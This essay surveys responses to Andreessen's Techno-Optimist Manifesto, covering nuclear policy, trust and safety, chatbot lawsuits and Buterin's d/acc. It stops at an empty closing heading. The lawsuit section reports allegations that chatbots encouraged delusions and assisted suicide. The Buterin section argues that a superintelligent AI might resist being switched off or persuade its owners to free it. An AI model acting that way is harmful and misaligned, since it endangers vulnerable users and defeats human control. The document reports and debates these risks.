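According to the manifesto, the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ...". A month earlier, on the Huberman Lab podcast, Marc Andreessen said the German Greens had come up with it in the 1970s solely to block nuclear power by demanding proof that reactors would never melt down.

This account is right about the decade and the country but wrong about the rest. The German word is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and *Vorsorge* means roughly foresight or making provision. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds it in German clean air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s, and in English from 1982. The most important of these laws is the Federal Immission Control Act, which *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, an entry by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, dates to 15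 March 1974. The Act covers air pollution, noise and the safety of industrial plants, but leaves the dangers of nuclear energy to a separate statute. The Green party did not exist until 1980, and the coalition of Social Democrats and liberals that passed the Act was then planning a large expansion of nuclear power.

That separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, already required reactor operators to take *Vorsorge* against damage, and one of its stated purposes was to promote nuclear energy. In 1978 Germany's constitutional court considered whether the law had to guarantee that a reactor could never have an accident. The court held that it did not, because such a demand would rule out almost any technology, and that citizens have to live with the risk that remains once engineers have done what practical reason requires. Andreessen makes nearly the same argument, though Germany is the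 country he blames.

*Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) traces the principle further back, to a German tradition of good household management from what it calls "the heyday of democratic socialism in the 1930s". That date can hardly be right, because the Nazis took power in January 1933 and banned the Social Democrats that summer. If the account were correct, Andreessen could claim a socialist origin for the principle, though not a Communist one.

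Andreessen's account is partly right. From the mid-1970s, opponents of nuclear power took up the existing principle of precaution and used it against reactors, in court and on the streets. In 1977 a court in Freiburg stopped a reactor at Wyhl because it wanted more protection against a burst pressure vessel. Higher courts reversed the decision, but the plant was never built. The principle need not have that effect, however. France wrote precaution into its constitution in 2005 and gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

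### What is right about the nuclear complaint

The historical error doesn't undermine Andreessen's larger point that rich countries made a serious mistake about nuclear power. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using one to replace coal prevents about 200 deaths a year and causes about one every four years. Coal plants with modern filters cause fewer deaths than that average, but still far more than nuclear power.

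Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated that the closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more than they otherwise would have. German coal power still fell by about half between 2011 and 2023, though it would have fallen faster with the reactors running. Andreessen was wrong when he told Huberman that the result of the closures was "a massive spike in use of coal".

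American regulators share the blame. They require operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", not just under a fixed limit. If a plant becomes cheaper to run, more safety spending starts to look reasonable, so some of the savings can go toward reducing doses that were already tiny. Andreessen credits Nixon with calling for 1,000 reactors but also blames him for creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Andreessen says then approved no new plant for 40 years. In fact, Gerald Ford signed the law that created the commission, and the gap between construction permits was 34 years, from 1978 to 2012. During that time, the commission allowed dozens of reactors already under construction to start up.

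Utilities had also lost interest. Before 1973 American demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade. Afterwards it grew by less than 3 percent a year. High interest rates also made any plant that took ten years to build very expensive. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The policy newsletter Slow Boring rejects blanket techno-optimism but agrees that activists in the 1970s succeeded in making nuclear power uneconomic. By 2024 this view was hardly controversial in Washington, where large majorities of both parties voted to make the commission work faster.

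### Replies from people who do the work

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, has written about internet law and moderation since the 1990s and later joined the board of the social network Bluesky. Andreessen once gave money towards Techdirt's legal defence and told his own staff to read the site. In Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), Masnick says he agrees with 60 to 70 percent of what Andreessen says, but objects that the "enemies" are mostly people trying to make technology useful enough to keep. He argues that reckless builders cause disasters, and that the resulting backlash brings much worse restrictions than a bit of care would have imposed.

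Masnick's main example is nuclear power, and he blames the excessive caution on Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A reader commented that American nuclear costs had started climbing around 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. The reader is right about the timing. Three Mile Island raised costs further, because regulators then demanded expensive changes to half-built plants, but it can't have caused the earlier increase. Air travel would have been a better example, because passengers came to trust it as it became safer.

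Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and the law professor Evelyn Douek discussed the manifesto on their podcast that week. The notes to Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 10/23* include the question of whether one can love technology and think about risk management at the same time, followed by "Tricky!" Stamos also trains people in risk management. He, Grossman and Pfefferkorn have posted *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook for their Stanford course. They call its subject a "forever war" because fraudsters and abusers adapt to every new defence.

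Since then most of the profession has said little in public. Meta dropped its American fact-checkers and loosened its speech rules in January 2025. More than half a year later, the journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* that he was still waiting for one senior figure to object. *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, also in Platformer, reports the replies he received. Many thought that protest wouldn't change anything. Others said they get results because they argue inside the company and avoid the press.

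Some of the sharpest criticism of trust and safety comes from its supporters. In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, the law professors Citron and Waldman recall that American companies spent decades citing their moderation to resist accountability for abuse. According to Tech Policy Press, they now expect laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act to turn trust and safety into a "zombie", with staff who work out how to satisfy the law instead of how to protect people. Andreessen also hates bureaucracy, and this criticism would have been much more useful to make than his argument about Communism.

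### The chatbot lawsuits

Character.AI soon became a test of Masnick's prediction about backlash. The company let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In March 2023, seven months before the manifesto, a16z led the investment that valued it at $1 billion. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

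The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. It has also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Even a safeguard that never weakened would be more likely to fail at some point in a longer conversation. If it works in 99.9 percent of replies, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 replies is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Companies find such failures by testing very long conversations, which is ordinary risk management.

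State governments have also taken up AI safety. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. A year later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts haven't decided these claims.

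The lawsuits can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 70,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and Andreessen could fairly call them part of the unseen. But referring a suicidal teenager to a human wouldn't deprive other users of anything. The backlash came much as Masnick had predicted, against a company that did employ safety staff.

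Lawsuits are also the main remaining check on companies when a society doesn't require proof of safety in advance. Companies release what they like and pay for the damage afterwards, which works only if they can pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, and the company says the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million. Suppose a firm worth $32 million has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $3.2 million. It has no financial reason to spend $10 million on safeguards, even if they would prevent all of the harm. Its investors may have even less reason to want that spending. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license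 Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, and the deal bought out the investors two months before Garcia sued.

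## Reception among founders, investors and technologists

The manifesto's best-known early admirers in the technology industry had close ties to Andreessen. Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, thanked a16z for a breath of fresh air and complained that popular culture and elite opinion were full of calls to slow down. A sceptical newspaper column, *I Read Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' So You Don't Have To* (Kelly, 2023), pointed out that a16z had invested in Coinbase. Andreessen is also a Coinbase director. Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, also praised the essay and sat on Coinbase's board. Another admirer, Steven Sinofsky, used to run Microsoft's Windows division and was a board partner at a16z.

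Their praise may well have been sincere, since people who share an outlook often go into business together. Armstrong had his own reason to welcome an attack on caution, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Coinbase that June. But praise from three men so close to Andreessen is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry thought.

Others defended Andreessen by attacking the press. Pirate Wires, a publication founded by Mike Solana of the venture firm Founders Fund, collected journalists' most hostile lines, such as Gizmodo's "Unabomber-style manifesto". That comparison deserved the mockery, because the Unabomber murdered people in the hope of destroying industrial society.

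### An overdue correction?

The writer Nadia Asparouhova made a more thoughtful case for accelerationism in The New Atlantis in early 2024, arguing that it corrected years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Until about 2016, she says, people in technology assumed that the public loved them and that the future would improve without any plan for improving it, an attitude the investor Peter Thiel called "indefinite optimism". The industry lost its confidence after many people blamed social media companies for Donald Trump's first election. By 2023 even the people building AI were warning the public about it.

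Beff Jezos similarly said that large companies had taught the engineers he knew "self-hatred", and he wanted an ideology in which builders were the heroes. This helps explain why e/acc appealed to people who don't work on AI, such as Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the note-taking company Notion.

Asparouhova describes the mood convincingly, but her evidence that accelerationism improved on the old optimism is weaker. She admits that e/acc has no agenda of its own. The practical projects she admires, such as a group that campaigns for better government in San Francisco, didn't depend on it. One of her examples of the old, vague optimism is Andreessen's own 2011 article about software "eating the world".

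She also finds it strange that technologists worry before anyone can point to harm. Biologists did much the same in 1974, when they paused some gene-splicing experiments that had not hurt anybody. Their caution didn't prevent a large biotechnology industry from growing after they resumed the work under safety rules.

Some sympathisers worried about the tone. The musician Grimes, who knows many people in technology, told e/acc's founders in March 2023, "You are freaking people out." She warned that they were giving non-profits a reason to demand regulation.

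### Optimists without an enemies list

Sam Altman expressed much of the manifesto's content without causing a row when he spoke at a conference about a day after it appeared. Jones (2023) compared the two in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*. Altman shared the manifesto's goal of abundant intelligence and energy, and its view that companies can't establish a product's safety in a laboratory without letting the public use it. The same week, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told people who wanted to stop AI that it was "not the problem but the solution".

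Jones is right that tone explains much of the difference in reception, though some of the disagreement was about substance. Jones treats Altman's comment that a universal basic income is "not enough" as the same point as Andreessen's remark about zoo animals, but Altman was then helping to pay for a study that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. He had also signed the May statement on the risk of extinction.

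Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, replied to the manifesto that he was "a techno-optimist, too". He thinks optimists should look for a technology's risks and work on them, instead of treating people who notice the risks as enemies. His best example is aviation, where strict airworthiness rules have made flying very safe. He misstates the manifesto's length as 11,000 words, about twice the real figure.

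Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, took a similar line in his 2025 book *Superagency*. He separates "zoomers", who want to go as fast as possible with little or no regulation, from "bloomers" like himself, who also want to go fast but expect to steer. Jason Crawford, who runs the Roots of Progress Institute, began publishing *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in instalments in 2024. He argues that technology is good because it serves human life and well-being, and that making it safe is part of progress. Andreessen could accept that technology is good for this reason, but Crawford's view of safety would be hard to reconcile with the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*'s list of ideas it opposes, which includes "risk management".

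### Buterin's "My techno-optimism"

Vitalik Buterin published the most substantial reply from within the industry in November 2023. Fortune (2023) put its length at 10,000 words, about twice that of the manifesto. Buterin had shown drafts to people on both sides, including Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at a16z, and Nate Soares, who runs an institute that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone.

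He starts by agreeing with Andreessen about the harm done by delay. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the two world wars and the Spanish flu, but the rise from better food, sanitation and medicine is far larger. He thinks American drug regulators are far too slow, and that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He calls the costs of even a ten-year delay "incredibly high".

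Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about direction. He describes opponents of technology as seeing safety behind us and dystopia ahead, and accelerationists as seeing danger behind and utopia ahead. He sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He therefore thinks people have to choose a path as well as a speed, and he doesn't believe that following the rule "maximize profit" will lead them to a good one.

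Buterin's evidence comes mostly from the environment. Later versions of a technology often solve problems that earlier versions caused, but only because people set out to solve them. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate persuaded governments and companies to pay for research. Buterin credits such deliberate effort, not "an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'".

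Andreessen could answer that competition between manufacturers then caused much of the fall in solar panel prices. That is true, and it is consistent with Buterin's argument, because he wants people to guide markets rather than abolish them.

### Why he treats AI differently

Buterin accepts that pessimists have usually been wrong about new inventions, from the printing press to the aeroplane. He thinks AI is different because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. Almost any goal, he argues, would give such a mind reasons to act against people, because it could use the Earth's resources and people might try to switch it off. He adds that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave some.

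He also doubts that people would keep control of a friendly AI. He asks readers whether, if an eight-year-old legally owned them as a slave, they could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free, and he thinks they could. He argues that competition makes the problem worse, because groups that let machines decide would outperform groups that insisted on human control, and people would end up as pets.

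Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, found this plausible but incomplete. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), he points out that computers have long played chess far better than people but show no sign of taking over the world championship. This example is weaker than it looks because the championship's rules exclude computers, while financial markets allow them and machines now do much of the trading.

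A third fear is that AI could strengthen dictators. Rulers have always needed thousands of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let 500 people run a country. This danger doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, so Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't address it.

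### How d/acc is supposed to work

Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that don't require them to trust a powerful central authority. He took its core idea from effective altruists, who call it differential technology development, and he also presents d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc.

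| Field | Threat | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected |
| Biological defence | Pandemics | Filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air |
| Cyber defence | Hackers and other obvious attackers | Proof that someone is a citizen without revealing who they are |
| Information defence | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, which adds context to posts on Twitter |

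Biological defence shows the attraction most clearly. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If cleaner air, better masks and a nasal vaccine each cut transmission by a third, and their effects multiply, the number becomes

3 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.9

Each case now leads to fewer than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks. None of the three measures would have been enough alone, and governments may not need to order anyone to stay at home.

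Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Suppose 95 of 100 left-wing users and 15 of 100 right-wing users approve of one note, while 50 on each side approve of another. The first has more support overall, 110 to 100, but the system favors the second because it appeals more evenly to both sides.

Buterin thinks better defences also make freedom easier to preserve, and he credits Switzerland's mountains with helping its decentralised democracy survive. Defence may help a free society last once people have built one, but mountains have also hindered invaders in Afghanistan, where nothing like Swiss government developed.

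### What d/acc leaves unsolved

Buterin admits that none of the four fields would stop a hostile superintelligence. He rejects two common plans for doing so, the first of which is to have a single international project build the most advanced AI. He ran nine polls, three on each of three social media platforms, asking whether people would rather let one group have a ten-year lead or delay AI by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The problem with this evidence, as Nielsen saw, is that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency are likely to dislike central control. The polls also had no option to carry on as before.

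Under the second plan, many companies build rival AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, because of his experience with Ethereum. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent of the network's validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Its share fell below 45 percent only because people worked to reduce it.

Vitalik Buterin prefers to bring humans and machines closer together, first with tools that use human guidance at every step, then with brain implants, and eventually perhaps by copying minds onto computers. His own argument about competition weakens this plan. If groups that leave people out of decisions outperform groups that keep them in, a machine that has to wait for input from a human brain will lose to one that doesn't. Only the last and most speculative stage, in which human minds run as fast as the machines, seems to avoid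 this problem.

Nielsen admires d/acc for combining several aims, but he asks who will pay for it. Like basic research, safety mostly benefits people who haven't paid for it, so private firms supply too little of it. He thinks Covid vaccine makers kept almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Andreessen regards innovators' small share of the value they create as a kind of philanthropy, but Nielsen sees it as a reason to expect too few vaccines.

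One good way for governments to change the market is to commit to buying a product before it is ready. In 2020 the American government agreed to buy vaccine doses before the trials had finished, which gave companies a reason to build factories early. Buterin gives no general account of how to change the market like this, so Nielsen's complaint is fair.

Nielsen's other main objection is harder to answer. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If any exist, the only protection may be not to discover them, and d/acc offers no way to avoid doing so. Smog and the ozone hole, which Buterin cites as hopeful examples, developed over decades and left people time to respond, but a recipe for ruin might not.

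### d/acc since 2023

Buterin's d/acc has attracted a modest following. In 2024 the start-up investor Entrepreneur First ran a programme for defensive technologies and advertised it with Buterin's 80,000 Hours interview. The firm paid founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Ethereum's developer conference held a one-day d/acc summit that November, where Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). A d/acc research group has set out to test the philosophy by analysing its categories.

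These sums are small beside the more than $15 billion that a16z raised in January 2026, enough for 60,000 investments of that size. But the comparison understates the money going into defence, because most vaccine makers and computer security firms have never used the label.

Buterin has also become more willing to consider slowing AI down. In his review of d/acc's first year, which a cryptocurrency news site carried as *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), he favoured making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. This goes much further than the 2023 pause letter and would need the kind of central authority that d/acc was meant to avoid. He suggested dividing control of this power among several international bodies.

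a16z has given Buterin a platform all the same. It has released a debate about AI between him and Guillaume Verdon, and recommends it beside the reissued Horowitz and Andreessen episode.

### Andreessen and Horowitz answer their listeners

Andreessen sounds milder discussing the manifesto on his podcast with Horowitz than he does in the text. Asked by a listener, through Twitter, what "effective pessimism" would look like, he conceded that people have used virtually every technology for both good and ill. His approach is to embrace a new technology and deal with the problems as they arise. He doubts that pessimists can stay moderate, because he thinks they soon become bitter and demand draconian policies.

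Horowitz said some of the more thoughtful critics had misread the essay as a call to let technology run wild. He compared new technologies to software, which always has bugs that need fixing, and mentioned the long effort to fight crime on the internet. This describes trust and safety work well, and critics such as Marcus would have had much less to object to if Andreessen had included it in the manifesto.

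Andreessen conceded two other points. He called the National Science Foundation "an outstanding investment" and accepted that private companies might not have done much of the research it funded. This answers much of the economists' complaint that he ignores public science. He also agreed with a Twitter user who said many inventors and artists work out of love, which the manifesto's line about love not scaling seemed to overlook.

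Andreessen was less successful when a listener asked how markets prevent monopolies, as the manifesto says they do. He had just said that a few large companies dominate most American industries and help to write their own regulations, and that being "pro business" is different from being "pro market". Horowitz added that old companies grow slow, citing Google's surprise at ChatGPT. But OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft, which was worth more than Google's parent company, and few start-ups can count on that kind of backing.

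Several of the pair's facts were wrong, and some of the errors affect their arguments:

- Andreessen said more people have smartphones and internet access than have electricity or running water at home. About nine in ten people had electricity at the time, and only about two in three used the internet. He was right that falling prices had spread phones remarkably fast.
- To show how vicious nature is, he mentioned a flood of molasses that drowned people in Boston. It happened in 1919, when a company's badly built storage tank burst and killed 21 people. Massachusetts responded with stricter rules on who could approve such structures.
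- He said Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph for sermons, and concluded that AI researchers have no special ability to predict what their inventions will do. Edison's published list of uses in 1878 put dictation first and music fourth. Edison did misjudge the main use, but Andreessen is a technologist who makes predictions too.
- Horowitz compared a basic income to Native American reservations, where he believed each resident receives $65,000 a year. No such general payment exists. One tribe in North Carolina does share casino profits with its members, and researchers found that children in the poorest families stayed in school longer and committed fewer minor crimes after the payments began.

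Andreessen and Horowitz began by dismissing a critical TechCrunch article, partly because, Horowitz said, its writers had gone to expensive schools. That dismissal is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's complaint about personal attacks.

### Public praise and private opinion

VentureBeat reported that the enemies list "shocked Silicon Valley", but it can't have shocked Armstrong. A few famous people's posts aren't enough to show what the whole industry thought. Founders who may want money from a16z have a reason to praise its co-founder, or at least to keep their objections to themselves. Employees of large companies may have had a reason to hide their support. Jezos and his friends used pseudonyms partly because they feared trouble at work, so support for their views could also have been wider than it looked.

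The economist Robin Hanson titled his reply to the manifesto "Which Political Axis", and Buterin lists it among the friendlier responses. Jezos said the old culture war between left and right had been replaced by a choice between acceleration and "degrowth". Asparouhova cites an informal poll from the period in which followers of e/acc divided about evenly between left and right. That split fits Jezos's claim, but the poll covered people who had already joined the movement, so it doesn't show how everyone else in technology would divide.

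In 2017, six years before the manifesto, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies. Most supported higher taxes on the rich and programmes for the poor, as Democrats do, but they were much closer to Republicans in their dislike of regulation, especially of labour markets. If those views had changed little by 2023, many founders would have agreed with Andreessen about rules and bureaucracy without sharing his contempt for "social responsibility".

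## Philosophy, creed or political programme?

Founders who side with Democrats on taxes and Republicans on regulation don't fit neatly into either party. Andreessen seems to have had people like them in mind when he called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He writes that some techno-optimists are left wing and some right wing, and that they focus on material things to give people more choice about how to live. On this view, technology and markets create wealth, and people can then argue about what to do with it.

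Andreessen's critics have described the manifesto as a religious creed, a sales pitch and a piece of politics. It could easily be all three.

### The religion of progress

Farrell calls the manifesto an "apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress", and the historian Adam Tooze sees in it an American "faith-based view of history". Tooze compares the repeated "We believe" to Christian statements of faith and places the manifesto in the tradition of Whig history, which presents the past as steady progress towards the present. Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) uses the word "catechism", although a catechism teaches by question and answer and the manifesto contains very few questions.

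The manifesto is partly a creed, because no evidence could change a believer's mind about some of its claims. Its wording alone doesn't make it one, since the American Declaration of Independence also states truths that its signers simply "hold". Economists can test Andreessen's claim that markets prevent monopolies by looking for monopolies. But they can't test his claim that more technology can solve any material problem, because if a problem persists, he can always say that people haven't developed enough technology yet. This allows him to dismiss a harmful side effect before anyone has found a remedy.

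Farrell also compares the techno-optimists to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman who died in 1825. The Saint-Simonians founded a church of science and industry, with hymns and a waistcoat that buttoned at the back so that nobody could dress without help. One of their journals declared that humanity's destiny was "to exploit and modify external nature to its greatest advantage". Andreessen expresses much the same ambition when he writes that "the lightning works for us". Farrell thinks both groups use the promise of a glorious future to dismiss present disagreements, and treat opponents of a small, self-appointed elite as enemies of progress.

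Hayek would have sided with Andreessen, who trusts markets, over the Saint-Simonians, who trusted the state. But Hayek valued markets partly because they let people with different aims trade without first agreeing on what matters, whereas Andreessen tells everyone what to aim for, including a thousandfold increase in energy use.

Farrell worries mainly that this faith leaves out politics. He draws on *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the gains from new machines have spread widely only when workers could organise and bargain for a share. Employers can use AI to help, replace or monitor their staff, and Acemoglu and Johnson regard that choice as political.

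Some sympathetic readers reject the religious reading. *For Whom Shall We Build?*, an essay in The New Atlantis, describes the manifesto as "(mostly) resistant to utopian temptations" and a welcome rejection of despair. It criticizes Andreessen for starting in the wrong place, because the future needs people before technology. Andreessen can hardly object to religious comparisons, since his June 2023 essay called people who fear AI a cult, but neither label shows that the people it describes are wrong.

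### What an investor's motive can show

Adam Lashinsky, a *Washington Post* columnist, called the manifesto a "self-serving cry for help", as Jones reported that week. Max Read made this charge most fully, and Observational Epidemiology's *Following up on yesterday's post* (2023) reproduces much of his argument. Read begins with Andreessen's earlier slogan, "It's time to build", and asks what Andreessen had built in the three and a half years since. He answers that a16z had put tens of millions of dollars into a video game he calls a Ponzi scheme and a company that sold records of who owned cartoon apes.

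Read offers two explanations for the manifesto. The first is marketing, since venture firms compete for start-ups and he thinks this kind of essay appeals to young right-wing founders of defence and surveillance companies. The second is a crisis in venture capital. He argues that after a decade of embarrassing failures, investors no longer looked reliable, workers had gained bargaining power, and economists had come to support industrial policy, in which governments direct money to chosen industries. A venture capitalist in that position might move into companies with government contracts while complaining about everyone holding him back. Read sees a contradiction in a16z's "American Dynamism" practice, which celebrates the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, both of which the government planned and paid for.

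Read was right about the slump and about a16z's move towards defence. American venture investment fell from about $350 billion in 2021 to about $170 billion in 2023, after interest rates rose. But the slump can't explain where Andreessen's views came from, because he had expressed similar ones in 2011 and 2020. At most it helps explain the timing and the bitter tone. By January 2026, when a16z raised more than $15 billion, its own crisis was clearly over, and it hadn't softened its views.

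Even if Read is entirely right about the motive, Andreessen's arguments could still be sound. Suppose an estate agent tells a buyer that a roof doesn't leak, and the buyer had thought the chances were even. An agent who is keen to sell might say this 95 percent of the time when the roof is sound and 80 percent of the time when it leaks. The chance that the roof is sound then rises only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

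A neighbour with nothing to gain might say the roof is sound 95 percent of the time when it is, but only 10 percent of the time when it leaks, which would raise the chance that it is sound to about 90 percent. If the agent hands over a surveyor's report, though, the buyer can check the report and largely ignore the agent's commission.

A writer's motive matters most when readers have to take the writer's word. Readers can check Andreessen's claim that innovators keep 2 percent of the value they create, because Nordhaus published his method. But Andreessen gives no evidence for his assurance that AI will always remain under human control. He listed "patron saints" instead of citing sources, which made readers rely on his word more than they needed to. His motive is also a reason to look for what he left out.

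Similarly, Andreessen's hypocrisy about housing doesn't weaken his argument for building more of it. In 2020 he complained that American cities don't build nearly enough. Two years later, as a reader of Farrell's post recalled, he and his wife opposed a plan to allow just over 100 multifamily homes in Atherton, the very expensive Californian town where they live. They wrote that the plan would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". This reflects badly on him, but if anything it supports his 2020 argument, because he and his wife expected new housing to push prices down.

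### Politics by another name

Meyer finds the claim that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy" implausible because the course of a society's progress is inherently political. He reads the manifesto as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, and calls its opening line, "We are being lied to", "ur-populist".

Andreessen's philosophy is political, even if it has no party, because it excludes people for their views on property and the state. His best reply is that he meant only that it is non-partisan, since someone can want more nuclear power and cheaper medicine while voting for either party. But he also takes sides on who should direct the economy and whether the state should pay everyone an income, and he names socialism and statism as enemies. That excludes the left-wing accelerationists Srnicek and Williams, who want faster technology as much as he does.

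The manifesto also has a foreign policy. Andreessen writes that economic, cultural and military strength all come from technology, and that a technologically strong America is "a force for good in a dangerous world". Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, agrees with the passage and points out that such paragraphs have been common in foreign policy journals for a century. Andreessen has since appeared on a podcast that American Moment advertises as working out "the foundations of the Techno-Optimist politics of tomorrow", though the hosts presumably chose that description.

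Ezra Klein calls these politics "reactionary futurism". In his *New York Times* column, which New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism [Starship Troopers]* (2023) quotes at length, he defines it as a reactionary's gloomy view of the present combined with "the futurist's starry imagining of the bright tomorrow". He thinks Andreessen's enemy is anyone who would tie technology to social goals or limit it.

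Klein's strongest evidence is that Andreessen writes at length about nuclear power but ignores the huge advances in solar, wind and batteries that public policy helped to bring about. Klein suspects Andreessen left them out because they reflect well on those he casts as villains. Klein agrees that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power, but adds that it has struggled in countries with very different rules. He also concedes that parts of the left undervalue ambition and individual achievement.

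The label "reactionary" fits the manifesto only partly. Reactionaries want to restore an earlier order, and Andreessen implies that things went wrong about sixty years ago. But he lists "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies, and he admires the 1960s for their nuclear reactors rather than their social hierarchy. In *Neo-reactionary futurism*, Sudbrack (2026) describes far-right leaders who promise to restore an idealised past and see techno-utopianism as a route to an illiberal future. The manifesto differs from that position in praising liberal democracy, regardless of what Andreessen has done since.

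Klein also predicted that the manifesto's contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth, and so slow the acceleration it called for. Many Americans have since turned against data centres, but they have electricity bills and noise to complain about, and few of them have probably read the manifesto. His prediction may have come true for reasons unrelated to Andreessen.

### The Little Tech Agenda

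Within two months of the manifesto, Horowitz announced that a16z would for the first time support political candidates according to their views on technology. In The Little Tech Agenda, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz call bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups and American technology supremacy a first-class political issue. They promise to support or oppose politicians "regardless of their positions on other issues". The agenda is openly political and narrower than the manifesto, in which Andreessen speaks for humanity.

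Some of the agenda repeats the manifesto's arguments. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that productivity growth is lower than before the 1970s, and that large companies use regulation to keep out new ones. They also credit universities and long-term government research for American success, which corrects an omission in the manifesto. The table compares the main policies that Andreessen or the firm has backed since 2023 with what he wrote in the manifesto.

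| Policy | Fit with the manifesto |
|---|---|
| Repeal of President Biden's AI order | Close, since he says any slowing of AI costs lives |
| American technology supremacy | Close, though it is a small part of the text |
| Lighter regulation of cryptocurrency | Loose, since he attacks bureaucracy only in general terms |
| Federal limits on state AI laws | Mixed, since he dislikes red tape but praises local decisions |
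| Letting large companies buy start-ups | Poor, since he names monopolies as an enemy |
| No tax on unrealised gains | None, since he proposes no tax policy |

An investor's interest explains the last two policies much better than the manifesto does. Venture firms usually get their money back when a start-up sells shares to the public or a larger company buys it, so a government that blocks takeovers removes one of their two main ways to sell. Allowing takeovers may also benefit the public, because founders may take more risks if they know they can sell. But a takeover can also remove a rival that would have put competitive pressure on a big company.

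Unrealised gains are increases in the value of something its owner hasn't sold. Biden proposed a minimum tax of 25 percent on the income of people worth more than $100 million, counting such gains as income. Suppose a founder's shares rise from almost nothing to $200 million. The tax could come to about $50 million, and she might have no way to sell enough shares to pay it. This is a reasonable objection, though the proposal would have let people whose wealth was mostly hard to sell postpone the tax on those assets in return for a charge. According to *The New York Times*, the plan moved Andreessen towards Trump.

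### Backing Trump

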